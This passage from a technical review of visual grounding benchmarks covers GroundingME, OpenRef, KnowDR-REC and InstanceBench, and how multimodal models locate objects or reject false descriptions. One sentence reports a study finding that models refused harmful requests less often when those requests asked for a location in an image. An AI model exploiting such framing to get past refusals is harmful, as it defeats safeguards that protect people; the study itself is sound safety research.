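The lowest scores may reflect how a model writes coordinates as much as how well it locates objects. Gemini 2.5's accuracy improved when the researchers asked for the vertical coordinate before the horizontal one. They left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 because those models' boxes were badly displaced, and no coordinate format they tried gave usable results. Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 31.4% across five prompts, with a spread of about two points.

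These models date from 2025, and the leaderboard that Li and colleagues maintain listed nothing newer as of February 2026. Later models have improved at finding objects. For instance, *GroundingPI* (2026) reports 95.1% for Qwen3.7-Max on RefCOCO at a threshold of 0.5, but RefCOCO is not designed to test rejection. *Actor as Its Own Critic* (2026) uses GroundingME but scores only the 804 items that don't test rejection. It is therefore unclear whether newer models reject false descriptions more often.

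### Tiny objects and model size

Larger models in the Qwen3-VL family are usually better at finding partly hidden objects, but there is no such pattern for tiny ones.

| Qwen3-VL model | Partly hidden | Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 21.3% | 36.0% |
| 4B | 45.3% | 48.7% |
| 8B | 56.0% | 16.0% |
| 32B | 60.7% | 7.3% |
| 30B (3B active) | 41.3% | 52.0% |
| 235B (22B active) | 72.7% | 35.3% |

The last two models use only part of their parameters for each word. Each score comes from 150 items, so the gap between 48.7% and 7.3% is far too large to be due to chance. The 8B model scores lower overall than the 4B model (31.0% against 33.9%), entirely because of the tiny objects.

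Image resizing could explain why tiny objects are hard in general. One of the benchmark's photographs is 7,680 pixels wide, and its target, a girl squatting on a wooden raft, measures 98 by 82 pixels. If a program shrank the image to a quarter of its width before passing it to the model, the girl would be about 24 pixels wide, less than two of the 14-pixel patches that some models use. Resizing would explain why the 32B model does so much worse than the 4B model only if the 32B model received a smaller copy of the image, and Li and colleagues don't report what resolution each model received.

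The coordinate format alone doesn't explain the pattern either. All sizes of Qwen3-VL use the same 0 to 1000 scale, and one horizontal step in this photograph is 7.7 pixels. Rounding to the nearest step can move an edge by at most 4 pixels, so an otherwise perfect box around the girl would still have an IoU of at least 0.86. Rounding alone could cause a miss only for the smallest targets, which are about 21 pixels across.

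A small consistent offset in some models' boxes would fit the scores better. If every box were 1% of the image width too far to the right, the girl's box would be off by 77 pixels and its IoU would fall to 0.12. A target 770 pixels wide would still pass, with an IoU of 0.82. *BOP-Refer* (2026), a benchmark for locating objects in two and three dimensions, found that Qwen3.5's boxes were about 4% of the image width too far to the right on every dataset. Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.6 had no such shift with the same prompt, and the researchers found no cause in their own code. Nobody has reported an offset for Qwen3-VL on GroundingME. Measuring how far its wrong boxes are from the tiny targets would show whether there is one.

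Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost points for such near misses even when it could use a tool to crop and enlarge the image. It scored 7.3% on tiny objects in this setup. Its box for the girl on the raft covers most of her, and no edge is more than 70 pixels out of place, but the IoU is only 0.24.

### What written reasoning changes

The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B averages 66.6% on fine differences, 74.5% on spatial relations, 43.3% on hidden or tiny objects and 5.7% on rejection. Compared with the version without thinking, it scores 25 points higher on spatial relations but 11 lower on hidden or tiny objects and 3 lower on fine differences.

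The two sets of results differ in more than whether the model wrote out its reasoning. The thinking version is a different model, which Alibaba trained separately. The researchers also averaged its scores over 16 randomly sampled answers per item, but used only the single most likely answer from the version without thinking. The sampling seems to matter little, because when the thinking version also gave its most likely answer, it scored 65.2%, 73.7%, 45.0% and 5.5%, all within two points of the averages.

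The difference in training is harder to dismiss, but three of the other models help separate its effect from that of reasoning. GLM-4.5V, MiMo-VL-7B and Seed-1.6-Vision are each a single model that can run with thinking on or off. The table shows each model's accuracy without thinking, then with it.

| Model | Fine differences | Spatial relations | Hidden or tiny | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
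| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 → 52.5% | 26.3 → 43.0% | 36.0 → 33.3% | 0 → 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.2 → 53.4% | 30.0 → 53.3% | 46.7 → 38.0% | 0 → 5.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.0 → 65.7% | 47.3 → 70.0% | 34.0 → 36.0% | 0 → 9.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 69.6 → 65.2% | 49.7 → 73.7% | 54.0 → 45.0% | 0 → 5.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 52.9 → 52.5% | 42.0 → 45.3% | 29.3 → 30.3% | 0.5 → 4.0% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.1 → 46.6% | 19.3 → 28.7% | 13.0 → 17.0% | 0 → 5.0% |
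| Seed-1.6-Vision | 59.8 → 59.3% | 58.7 → 72.7% | 42.7 → 41.7% | 1.0 → 1.5% |

All seven models do better on spatial relations with thinking. This makes sense because a model asked to find the flag with five more to its right can list and count the flags before it answers.

The thinking versions of Qwen3-VL score between 4 and 10 points lower on fine differences, which fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that thinking generally lowers accuracy on tasks that depend on perception. In the three models that let users turn thinking on or off, however, accuracy on fine differences changes by −0.4, +2.5 and −0.5 points, and MiMo-VL-7B also improves on hidden or tiny objects. Much of the loss in Qwen3-VL may therefore come from how Alibaba trained the thinking versions rather than from writing out reasoning.

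Whether thinking improves the overall score depends on the mix of items. For Qwen3-VL-235B, gains on the spatial items raise the overall score by about 7 points and gains on the rejection items raise it by 1, while losses in the other two categories lower it by between 3 and 4. On a benchmark without relations or counting, the thinking version would probably score lower than the non-thinking one.

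### Choosing one of sixteen answers

The thinking version gives different answers to the same item on different attempts, so Li and colleagues tried picking the best of 16. A judge model compared the answers in pairs, kept the one with the better reasoning from each pair, and repeated this until one was left. Its instructions were to check whether the reasoning covered every detail in the description, reflected a close examination of the image, contained no contradictions and supported the final answer.

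With Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge, overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.3%. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 79.7% on spatial relations and from 5.7% to 15.9% on rejection. Nearly half of the overall gain came from the rejection items. The method takes a lot of compute, since it needs 16 full answers and 15 comparisons for every description.

The judge was useful even without the image. Given only the reasoning, the text-only model DeepSeek-R1 raised the overall score by 2.9 points and rejection to 15.4%. Qwen3-VL-235B, given the image and the final answers but not the reasoning, raised the overall score by only 2.4 points and rejection to 11.0%. The reasoning text must therefore contain signs that distinguish good answers from bad ones.

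A judge can only choose among the 16 answers it receives, so a score of 15.9% means that at least 32 of the 201 false descriptions had at least one rejection among their answers. A perfect judge would probably score higher, but the paper doesn't report that score.

### A child in the wrong clothes

One rejection item describes a young child with light hair, a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers. The photograph shows a child with light hair and a white shirt, but the shirt has short sleeves and the child is wearing blue shorts. No other child in the photograph fits the description better.

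Li and colleagues print two of the thinking version's attempts at this item. In both, the model detects that the sleeves and trousers do not match. In one, it concludes that no child fits the description and outputs "null". In the other, it returns the child's box, reasoning that the description may contain an error and that this is the only child with light hair and a white shirt.

The second attempt counts as a failure, although the model recognized the clothes and interpreted the description correctly. It had enough information to reject the description but treated the mismatch as the speaker's mistake. This may also explain how a judge that can't see the image helps, because it can find an excuse for a mismatch in the text alone.

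A single example doesn't show how often this happens. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers came after the model noticed the false detail, and when thinking is turned off, there is no reasoning to inspect. Some descriptions also contain much smaller errors than two wrong items of clothing. In one item, the only false detail appears to be the text on a price label, which a model could easily miss.

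### Training a model to reject

Multimodal models may so rarely reject descriptions that match nothing in the image because their training data contain few of them. To test this, Li and colleagues took 30,000 examples from RefCOCOg and made 30,000 unmatched ones by changing the descriptions. They drew five training sets of 30,000 examples each from these, with different proportions of unmatched descriptions, and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on each set.

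The table shows results on RefCOCOg's validation set, on unmatched versions of its descriptions, and on GroundingME. The last column combines the published scores for the three categories that have a target.

| Unmatched : matched in training | RefCOCOg, matched | RefCOCOg, unmatched | GroundingME, rejection | GroundingME, other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.2% | 30.5% | 0% | 38.8% |
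| 1:8 | 90.4% | 83.5% | 3.5% | 32.8% |
| 1:4 | 89.9% | 87.9% | 8.0% | – |
| 1:2 | 88.1% | 92.3% | 11.4% | 33.0% |
| 1:1 | 86.8% | 94.8% | 16.4% | 31.5% |
| 2:1 | 83.1% | 97.3% | 27.9% | 25.5% |

On RefCOCOg, when the remedy uses one unmatched description for every two matched ones, the model rejects 92.3% of the false descriptions and still finds real targets about as often as before.

On GroundingME, rejection accuracy rises from 0% to as much as 27.9% after training, but accuracy on the other categories falls from 38.8% to 33.0% or lower. The two best results come from different training sets. The model that reaches 27.9% on rejection scores only 25.5% on the other categories. It correctly rejects 56 more descriptions than the original model but misses 107 more targets. Overall accuracy falls after training in every case.

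Learning to reject probably explains only part of the lost accuracy. At a ratio of 1:8, where one in nine training examples is unmatched, the model rejects only 3.5% of the false descriptions in GroundingME but has already lost 6 points on the other categories. Accuracy falls most on hidden or tiny objects, from 36.0% to 24.3%. Training on RefCOCOg's smaller photographs and shorter descriptions could have caused this by itself. The paper doesn't test a copy fine-tuned only on matched descriptions, which would have shown how much this training contributed.

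As the share of unmatched descriptions rises, accuracy on fine differences also falls, from 57.4% at 1:8 to 40.2% at 2:1. These items are the most similar to the rejection items, so the model may also be rejecting descriptions that do match the image. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, either for the trained models or for the original 25.

Before any extra training, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 30.5% of the unmatched RefCOCOg descriptions, so it can reject descriptions despite its 0% on GroundingME. RefCOCOg's descriptions are short, so changing one word can alter much of the content. A 40-word description with one false detail still has many true ones that point to a particular object.

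### How OpenRef measures rejection

*Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a measure that distinguishes hesitant wrong guesses from confident ones, which a count of rejections does not. It also introduces OpenRef, a benchmark of 32,735 expressions over 17,586 images, including drone photographs, dark scenes and some synthetic pictures. A model created the unmatched expressions by changing a colour, position, category or name, and people then removed the ambiguous ones.

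The measure is called N3R, for "negative relative rejection reliability". Suppose a model responds to an unmatched expression with boxes whose confidences are c₁, c₂ and so on. The score for that expression is

(1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × …

and N3R is the average over all unmatched expressions. A model that draws no box scores 1. One box with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.1, one with a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.5, and two boxes with a confidence of 0.5 score 0.25. For a multimodal model that doesn't report confidence, Wu and Zhang use the average probability that it assigned to the coordinates it wrote.

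The table compares N3R with the plain share of unmatched expressions that a model rejected. It also includes F1, which measures accuracy on expressions with targets and penalises both missed objects and extra boxes. The last column shows the share rejected after a second check that Wu and Zhang designed.

| Model | F1, real targets | Rejected | N3R | Rejected after second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
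| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.2% | 32.8% | 38.1% | 90.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 40.8% | 43.8% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| Keye-VL-1.5-8B | 40.7% | 58.0% | 70.3% | 74.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 58.9% | 70.6% | 78.7% | 66.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 35.3% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 93.7% |
| Mistral-3 | 5.9% | – | 70.9% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.7% | – | 84.6% | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.1% | – | 90.9% | – |

N3R can change which model looks more reliable. LLaVA-OneVision rejects slightly more expressions than GLM-4.6V, but GLM-4.6V has the higher N3R because it is less confident in the wrong boxes it draws. This lower confidence would be useful to an application that can ignore boxes below a confidence threshold.

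However, the confidence values are a questionable guide to the model's certainty that the object exists, because the probability of a coordinate mainly reflects uncertainty about where an edge lies. The probabilities could be low for a dog that the model detects reliably if the end of its tail is hard to locate. They could also be high for a precise box around an object that may not match the description.

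A model can also easily score well on N3R by finding nothing, and one that never drew a box would score 100%. Mistral-3 scores 70.9% although it can barely locate real targets, and Qwen2-VL-7B has the highest N3R score but one of the lowest F1 scores. Of the models in the table, only Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.6V do fairly well on both metrics.

Models reject expressions much more often on OpenRef than on GroundingME, and the main reason seems to be the kind of edit. Qwen3-VL-2B rejects 91.7% of expressions with the wrong landmark and 56.1% of those with the wrong celebrity, but only 12.1% of those with the wrong logo, 4.0% in complex scenes and none of those with a wrong ordinal such as "third". The landmark and celebrity groups account for most of its 32.8% average. GroundingME's edits, which change one detail of an ordinary object, are more like those in the other three groups.

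In the second check, the model counts the objects that fit the expression and, separately, draws boxes around them. If the count and the number of boxes differ, the model looks again with information about the mismatch. If it then returns no boxes, but the original count and number of boxes were both above zero, the system restores the original boxes.

The check raised Qwen3-VL-2B's rejection rate on unmatched expressions from 32.8% to 90.8% without any training. Because of the rule about restoring boxes, the check can add a rejection only where the model counted zero objects. So for at least 58% of the unmatched expressions, the model drew a box but also counted zero matching objects. Its F1 on real targets rose slightly, from 54.2% to 56.5%. But GLM-4.6V rejected fewer expressions after the check than before.

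### Expressions that depend on outside knowledge

A photograph may not contain enough information to show that a description is false. *KnowDR-REC* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests expressions that identify a person by facts about their life, such as a prize they won or a role they held in a given year. In each of its 1,042 items, a model has to work out who the person is and then find them in a photograph with at least three other people.

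To make an unmatched expression, GPT-4o breaks the original into a subject, a relation, an object and a time, then changes only one of the four and rewrites the sentence. For instance, changing the year of a Nobel prize makes the description refer to a different laureate. People checked that nobody in the photograph fitted the new description. The benchmark also pairs some original expressions with unrelated photographs, and most models reject these expressions much more often than the edited ones.

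Jin and colleagues tested rejection in two ways. First, they asked for a box as usual and counted how often the model drew one. They also asked whether the described person was in the image, using equal numbers of true and false descriptions so that guessing would score 50%. The last two columns below give the share of boxes that land on the original person when the expression is true and when it is unmatched.

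| Model | Draws a box for an unmatched expression | Yes/no accuracy | On the person, true expression | On the same person, unmatched expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% | 79.4% | 21.9% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3% | 82.0% | 44.1% | 1.0% |
| Grok-2 Vision | 83.5% | 78.5% | 56.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 70.7% | 57.4% | 72.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 52.5% | 51.7% | 64.6% | 59.6% |
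| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.2% | 54.8% | 71.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 52.3% | 60.6% | 52.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to draw a box for only 3% of unmatched expressions, but it does well on the yes/no question. It scored 79.4% on a balanced set, so it must have answered "no" to at least 59% of the false descriptions, even if it got every true one right. Asking for a box seems to suppress an answer that the model can give in another format.

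This only partly explains the other models' results. The Qwen models in the table score between 52% and 57% on the yes/no question, so they mostly can't tell the edited descriptions from the true ones in either format. Telling a model that it may reject a description is also not enough. GroundingME's prompt did this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still rejected only 7.0% of the benchmark's false descriptions.

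A similar gap appears when models should decline because a request is harmful. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All five refused harmful requests less often when they asked for a location in an image than when they were ordinary questions.

Jin and colleagues also found that models often choose the original person after an edit has made the description false. Qwen-VL-Plus boxes that person 59.6% of the time, only 5 points less often than with the true description. Jin and colleagues suspect that the models have memorised links between people and photographs. But a description with one changed fact still fits the original person better than it fits anyone else in the picture, so a model that picks the closest match would do the same.

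The choice of photographs may contribute too. The researchers found them by searching Wikipedia for the person's name, so the target is probably often the most prominent person in the picture. That would help explain why Qwen-VL-Max finds the right person 59.0% of the time even when it infers the wrong name. Picking at random among four or more people would succeed at most 25% of the time.

### Whether choosing the nearest match is a mistake

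GroundingME's prompt requires every detail of the description to be accurate and lets the model reject a description that doesn't match. A model that returns a box around the child in blue shorts has therefore not followed the instructions, even if it made a sensible guess about what the speaker meant.

Outside benchmarks, people often misremember details, and a helpful listener allows for that. If someone asks a photo editor to brighten the child in the black trousers, and the only child in the picture is wearing blue shorts, they very likely mean that child, and refusing would be pedantic. A model that rejected every imperfect description would also lose accuracy on the RefCOCO family, because many of its labels are faulty.

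This defence is weaker when there are several near matches. Suppose one child has a long-sleeved white shirt and blue shorts, and another has a short-sleeved white shirt and black trousers. Each differs from the description in one detail, and you can't tell from the description which detail is the mistake. Most GroundingME photographs contain at least five objects of the target's category, so the nearest match will often be less obvious than in the printed example.

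The consequences of a wrong guess also matter. A robot asked for the bottle labelled "50 mg" should not bring the only bottle on the shelf if it is labelled "500 mg", even if every other detail fits. The same applies when the speaker is wrong about the situation rather than the wording. Someone who describes a car as having its doors closed may need to know that they are open.

In many of these cases, the most useful reply would be the nearest match with a note on what doesn't fit. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B had the information it needed to do this for the child, but its final answer was a box with no warning, and a program that reads only the coordinates would treat that box like any other. GroundingME, OpenRef and KnowDR-REC all score a box for an unmatched description as an error, even if the model also points out the mismatch.

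## InstanceBench and one object described in several ways

People can describe the same object in very different words. In a robot experiment from *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), participants called an apple "the red object", "the round object", "apple in middle" and "fruit". Most benchmarks score each expression separately, so a model's total score doesn't show whether it would find the same apple from all four descriptions.

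*InstanceBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the photograph and the target fixed while changing the description. (This is a different group from the GroundingME researchers, whose first author is also named Li.) For example, one person in a crowded photograph might be described as "the second person from the left" and as "the person beside the bicycle". The first description requires a system to put the people in order and count, while the second requires it to find the bicycle and check who is next to it.

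### Nine ways to single out an object

Li and colleagues use the term "referential logic" for the kind of evidence an expression relies on, and they sort expressions into nine categories, grouped into five families.

| Family | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | Direct evidence | "the suitcase with the broken handle" |
| Selection within a group | Ordinal | "the second wine bottle from the left" |
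| Selection within a group | Extremal | "the leftmost visible person" |
| Selection within a group | Comparison | "the larger of the two pizza slices" |
| Selection within a group | Subgroup | "the middle chair among the three chairs around the small table" |
| One anchor | One anchor | "the cat under the wooden table" |
| Several anchors | Joint anchors | "the dark suitcase between the wooden crate and the tan suitcase" |
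| Several anchors | Nested anchors | "the chair next to the table behind the sofa" |
| Exclusion | Exclusion | "the person not wearing a hat" |

An expression belongs to a category only if a reader needs that category's logic to find the target. If a photograph shows one woman, dressed in red, among several men, "the woman in red" doesn't test colour, because "woman" is enough to identify her. The benchmark would use "the person in red" instead. This makes the expressions good tests but slightly unnatural, since someone looking for her would almost certainly say "woman".

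Every photograph contains at least four objects of the target's category, so each target has at least three distractors. The photographs come from the RefCOCO family and from OpenImages, which the researchers added because most eligible RefCOCO targets were people. The full dataset has 25,077 expressions for 9,264 targets. The test set covers 2,918 targets in 2,000 photographs, with two main expressions for each target.

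### Drafting and checking the expressions

GPT-5.5 drafted the expressions, and people then corrected them:

1. GPT-5.5 receives the photograph and the target's mask, and lists the categories of logic that could single out the target.
2. A program picks two of these, preferably from different families, and favours categories that are still scarce in the dataset.
3. GPT-5.5 writes one expression for each. The "minimal" expression contains only what its logic requires, and the "variant" identifies the same target by other evidence.
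4. An annotator checks that both expressions are correct, unambiguous and natural, and rewrites them if necessary. A different annotator then checks the result.

The annotators kept 93.7% of the 9,885 targets. This rate is high partly because they could repair a bad draft. People wrote 40.4% of the final expressions, as replacements or additions.

Li and colleagues also asked two people who had never seen the items to identify the objects described by 300 of the expressions. All the objects in the target's category had random numbers, and nothing indicated which was correct. One annotator picked the right object 95.3% of the time and the other 98.3%, so the great majority of the expressions are clear to a careful reader. The annotators assigned the same family to 91.7% of the expressions, with a kappa of 0.89.

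### Scoring an object instead of an expression

The 22 systems in the main ranking output masks, so overlap is measured in pixels instead of box area. Mean IoU averages this overlap over all expressions. A stricter measure counts an object as solved only if the masks for both of its expressions reach an IoU of 0.7.

If a system's masks for the two descriptions of an object have IoUs of 0.85 and 0.05, the mean is 0.45, but the object doesn't count as solved because one IoU is below 0.7. An object whose two masks both have an IoU of 0.45 has the same mean and also doesn't count as solved, but the cause is more likely to be poor outlines than masking the wrong object.

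To separate these errors, a program compares the predicted mask P with the mask G of each annotated object of the target's category. It calculates

|P ∩ G| / √(|P| × |G|)

which is the number of pixels they share, divided by the geometric mean of their areas. The program assigns the prediction to the object with the highest score, provided that this score is at least 0.10 and exceeds the next highest by at least 0.05. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unassigned.

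Suppose two people in a photograph each cover 10,000 pixels, and one of them is the target. A predicted mask of 4,000 pixels, all inside the target, has an IoU of 0.40. It scores 0.63 for the target and 0 for the other person, so the system chose the right person but outlined her badly. A mask that covers both people completely has a higher IoU, 0.50, but scores 0.71 for each of them. The program can't assign this mask to either person, so it counts as a failure to choose the target.

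### Results for mask-producing systems

SAMTok has the highest mean IoU, 67.1%. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAMTok* that it lets a multimodal model write any mask as two special tokens, which a decoder based on SAM 2 turns back into pixels. They trained the conversion on 209 million masks. The 3-billion-parameter version does very well on the older RefCOCO family of tests. *SPiXSeg* (Tiwary, Dutta and Prathosh, 2026) lists its average accuracy there as 90.2% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, scored with boxes around its masks.

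The table shows six of the 22 systems. The column for objects with only one good mask follows from the two columns before it.

| System | Mean IoU | Expressions reaching 0.7 | Objects with both at 0.7 | Objects with only one at 0.7 | Objects with both at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMTok | 67.1% | 71.2% | 59.6% | 23.2% | 32.4% |
| X2SAM | 65.9% | 68.5% | 56.6% | 23.8% | 38.7% |
| UniPixel-7B | 62.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% | 22.7% | 24.6% |
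| Sa2VA-2B | 58.8% | 59.1% | 45.4% | 27.5% | 21.8% |
| EVF-SAM2 | 55.4% | 54.8% | 39.1% | 31.4% | 18.6% |
| LAVT (RefCOCO version) | 34.1% | 29.2% | 14.7% | 29.1% | 5.1% |

For 23.2% of objects, SAMTok produces a good mask from one correct description but not from the other. It fails on both for only 17.2%. The 23.2% share is more informative than the gap Li and colleagues emphasise, between SAMTok's mean IoU of 67.1% and the 59.6% of objects it solves under both descriptions. That gap means little by itself, because the first figure is an average overlap and the second is a pass rate, which always falls when two successes are required.

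Scores vary even more with the source of the photograph than with the description. SAMTok solves 75.3% of the targets in COCO photographs but 43.7% of those in OpenImages photographs, and X2SAM's scores are 75.5% and 37.6%. Both systems were trained on the RefCOCO family's COCO photographs, so familiarity is one possible reason for the gap. The two sources also differ in their object categories and mix of logics, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

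### General-purpose models on the same objects

Li and colleagues tested general-purpose multimodal models separately because most of them output boxes rather than masks. In one setup, SAM 3, a newer segmentation model from Meta, converted the model's box into a mask. Qwen3.8-27B reached a mean IoU of 69.8% and solved 63.5% of the objects under both descriptions, slightly ahead of SAMTok. CogVLM-Grounding, which scores around 90% on the RefCOCO family, had an accuracy of 67.1% at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

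In another setup, numbered yellow boxes surrounded all the annotated objects of the target's category, and the model only had to give the number of the right box. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly for 76.3% of the expressions, and it got both expressions right for 65.2% of the objects. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8% and 56.5%. Human annotators scored much higher, 95% and 98%, on a similar task with a sample balanced across the categories.

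Numbered boxes seem to make the task harder for some models, even though the model doesn't have to locate anything. Qwen3.8-27B chose the right object under both descriptions 69.8% of the time when it wrote its own boxes, but only 54.2% when it picked a number. Perhaps the numbered boxes clutter a crowded photograph, or the model has had more practice with coordinates. The scores for Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore understate how well they follow the descriptions.

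### Ordinals, exclusions and chains of anchors

Systems are much better at some kinds of description than others. The table gives mean IoU by category for the two leading systems and for LAVT, a small specialised system from 2022.

| Category | Expressions | SAMTok | X2SAM | LAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | 1,273 | 78.8% | 79.2% | 49.4% |
| Extremal | 401 | 76.8% | 73.8% | 58.4% |
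| Comparison | 113 | 69.2% | 74.1% | 41.0% |
| One anchor | 1,830 | 67.7% | 66.0% | 27.3% |
| Subgroup | 321 | 65.5% | 60.6% | 41.0% |
| Joint anchors | 635 | 60.3% | 58.7% | 24.4% |
| Ordinal | 403 | 57.8% | 57.9% | 31.6% |
| Exclusion | 653 | 54.6% | 54.0% | 19.9% |
| Nested anchors | 207 | 52.1% | 47.8% | 16.6% |

These raw scores mix the effect of the logic with differences between the photographs. The researchers therefore repeated three of the comparisons for four systems, using expressions matched by object category, photograph source, target size, expression length and number of same-category objects.

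Ordinal expressions remained harder than extremal ones, by 10 points for X2SAM, 17 for SAMTok, 21 for X-SAM and 26 for UniPixel. A system can find the leftmost bottle by searching near the edge of the group, but it has to separate the bottles from each other to find the second from the left. Qwen3-VL-235B had a similar weakness with counting on GroundingME.

Models scored 7 to 13 points lower with nested anchors than with a single spatial anchor, although UniPixel's drop was just within the margin of error. Joint anchors lowered scores by only 2 or 3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from having to resolve one anchor to find the next than from the number of anchors. On CopsRef, the stronger models showed no such drop for chains, but most of its expressions can be resolved without the relations.

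Exclusion is one of the hardest categories in InstanceBench. The target may be the only person without a hat, so the system has to check everyone and choose whoever is left. In contrast, negation seemed to help Qwen3.6-35B on Ref-Adv (2026), where the negated detail usually points to a single hard distractor.

### Wrong objects and poor outlines

Li and colleagues examined 5,289 masks from SAMTok, X2SAM, UniPixel, Sa2VA and X-SAM that had an IoU below 0.7. They included only expressions that use anchors. The table shows the distribution of these masks.

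| Category | Another object of the same category | Not assignable | Right object, poor outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 54.2% | 19.2% | 26.6% |
| Joint anchors | 58.4% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Nested anchors | 52.7% | 22.0% | 25.3% |

The researchers attribute about three quarters of the failures to choosing the wrong object. This total includes the masks that the program couldn't assign, some of which may cover the target along with a neighbour or fall on an object that has no mask in the source data. Even without them, more than half of the failures are clear cases of picking another object of the same category. The wrong-object share stays between 73% and 77% when the assignment thresholds are changed.

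The split applies to expressions with anchors, where a wrong choice is especially likely. It could look different for expressions without one, such as "the suitcase with the broken handle". It also depends on the IoU threshold. When the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the share of objects that SAMTok solves under both descriptions falls from 59.6% to 32.4%. A mask that reaches 0.7 is already on the right object, so all of those additional failures come from inaccurate outlines. Outlines would account for much more of the problem in photo editing, where a ragged edge is visible.

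When both masks are on the target, they overlap each other by 90% to 99% on average, depending on the system. The outline therefore barely depends on the wording. (This doesn't prove that the outline is accurate, because both masks could miss the same foot.)

Wrong choices of object make up a smaller share of failures on the older tests than on InstanceBench. Tiwary and colleagues sorted the errors of SPiXSeg, which builds a mask by selecting from up to 64 regions already cut by another program. On the RefCOCO family, it selected a wrong or extra object, or missed the target, for 9.9% of expressions. For another 8.9%, it found the right object but left out pieces or added some. These categories don't match InstanceBench's exactly, and the system is different, but one would expect a higher share of wrong objects on InstanceBench, where every photograph has at least three distractors.

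### Whether success carries over to another description

A system that finds an object from one description should be more likely to find it from another. Li and colleagues tested this on 988 objects, each with a minimal expression, a paraphrase with the same logic, and a variant with different evidence. When the eight systems chose the right object from the minimal expression, they also chose it 94% to 98% of the time from the paraphrase and 79% to 89% of the time from the variant.

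Part of that drop could arise because the variants are harder. To allow for this, the researchers used an index that compares joint success with what the separate success rates would predict. Let a and b be the success rates for two descriptions, and j the share of objects for which both succeed. The index is

(j − ab) / (min(a, b) − ab)

Suppose a system finds 80% of the objects from the minimal expression, 70% from the variant, and 62% from both. If the successes were unrelated, it would find 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% from both. It could find at most 70% from both, the lower of the two rates. The index is therefore (0.62 − 0.56) / (0.70 − 0.56) = 0.43. A value of 0 means success with one description gives no information about success with the other, and 1 means the successes coincide as often as the two rates allow.

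The index ranges from 0.57 to 0.77 for paraphrases, and from 0.06 (EVF-SAM2) to 0.34 (ConverSeg) for variants, with SAMTok at 0.15. So rewording a description is a fairly minor problem for these systems. Researchers have worked on it for some time, and *Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations* (2023) trained a model to highlight the same region when synonyms replaced words in a phrase.

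The low values for variants could arise because a system handles each kind of description imperfectly and fails on different objects for each. "The second from the left" is hard in a dense crowd, and "the one in the red cap" is hard when the cap is tiny. The system's interpretations of the photograph need not contradict each other. Either way, a user can't infer much from one successful request about whether the next one will work.

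Models' scores also vary with who is speaking in a conversation. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025) gave models dialogue from pairs of people matching pictures of baskets, and GPT-4o scored 32 points higher with one pair's dialogue than with another's. The study suggests that some pairs put more information into their words.

### Replacing the expression with a category name or another expression

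One explanation for all these failures is that the systems barely use the text, as Cirik and colleagues found for word order in 2018. Li and colleagues tested this on SAMTok, X2SAM, UniPixel and X-SAM by changing the expression in two ways.

They first replaced each minimal expression with the name of the target's category, such as "person". Mean IoU fell by 37 to 45 points. With at least four people in the photograph, a system that picks one at random is right at most a quarter of the time, and a system that outlines all of them also scores poorly. The drop shows that the systems were using the rest of the expression.

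The researchers then replaced an expression with one that describes another object of the same category in the same photograph. This was possible for 1,370 expressions. Between 90% and 94% of the predictions moved towards the newly described object, and the masks overlapped it by 77% to 81% on average. These overlaps are well above the systems' usual scores but close to their scores on COCO photographs, so the photographs that allowed a swap may have been easier than average.

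A system can pass both tests without following the logic of an expression. Suppose the new expression is "the person to the left of the bicycle", and the system chooses a person near a bicycle. If only one person is near it, the prediction moves to the correct person and the swap counts as a success, although the system ignored "to the left of". The same system will make mistakes in photographs with someone on each side of the bicycle. Replacing the whole expression changes its nouns, adjectives and relations together, so the result can't show which of them the system used.

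The results are compatible with those from 2018, because a system that relies mostly on nouns and adjectives would perform only slightly worse with shuffled words but much worse when given only "person".

Extra guidance at test time didn't help much. Naming the required logic in the prompt lowered mean IoU by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Asking the systems to consider the candidates before answering changed mean IoU by −2.1 to +0.1 points. For expressions that select within a group, removing the context around the same-category objects changed it by −1.5 to +2.3 points.

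### Retraining on expressions with controlled logic

Training on better expressions had a larger effect. Li and colleagues continued training LAVT and DETRIS, two specialised systems, on 1,980 targets in 930 COCO photographs. They changed only the text, keeping the photographs, masks and number of training steps the same. One version used the original RefCOCO-family expressions, one used the new expressions, and one used half of each.

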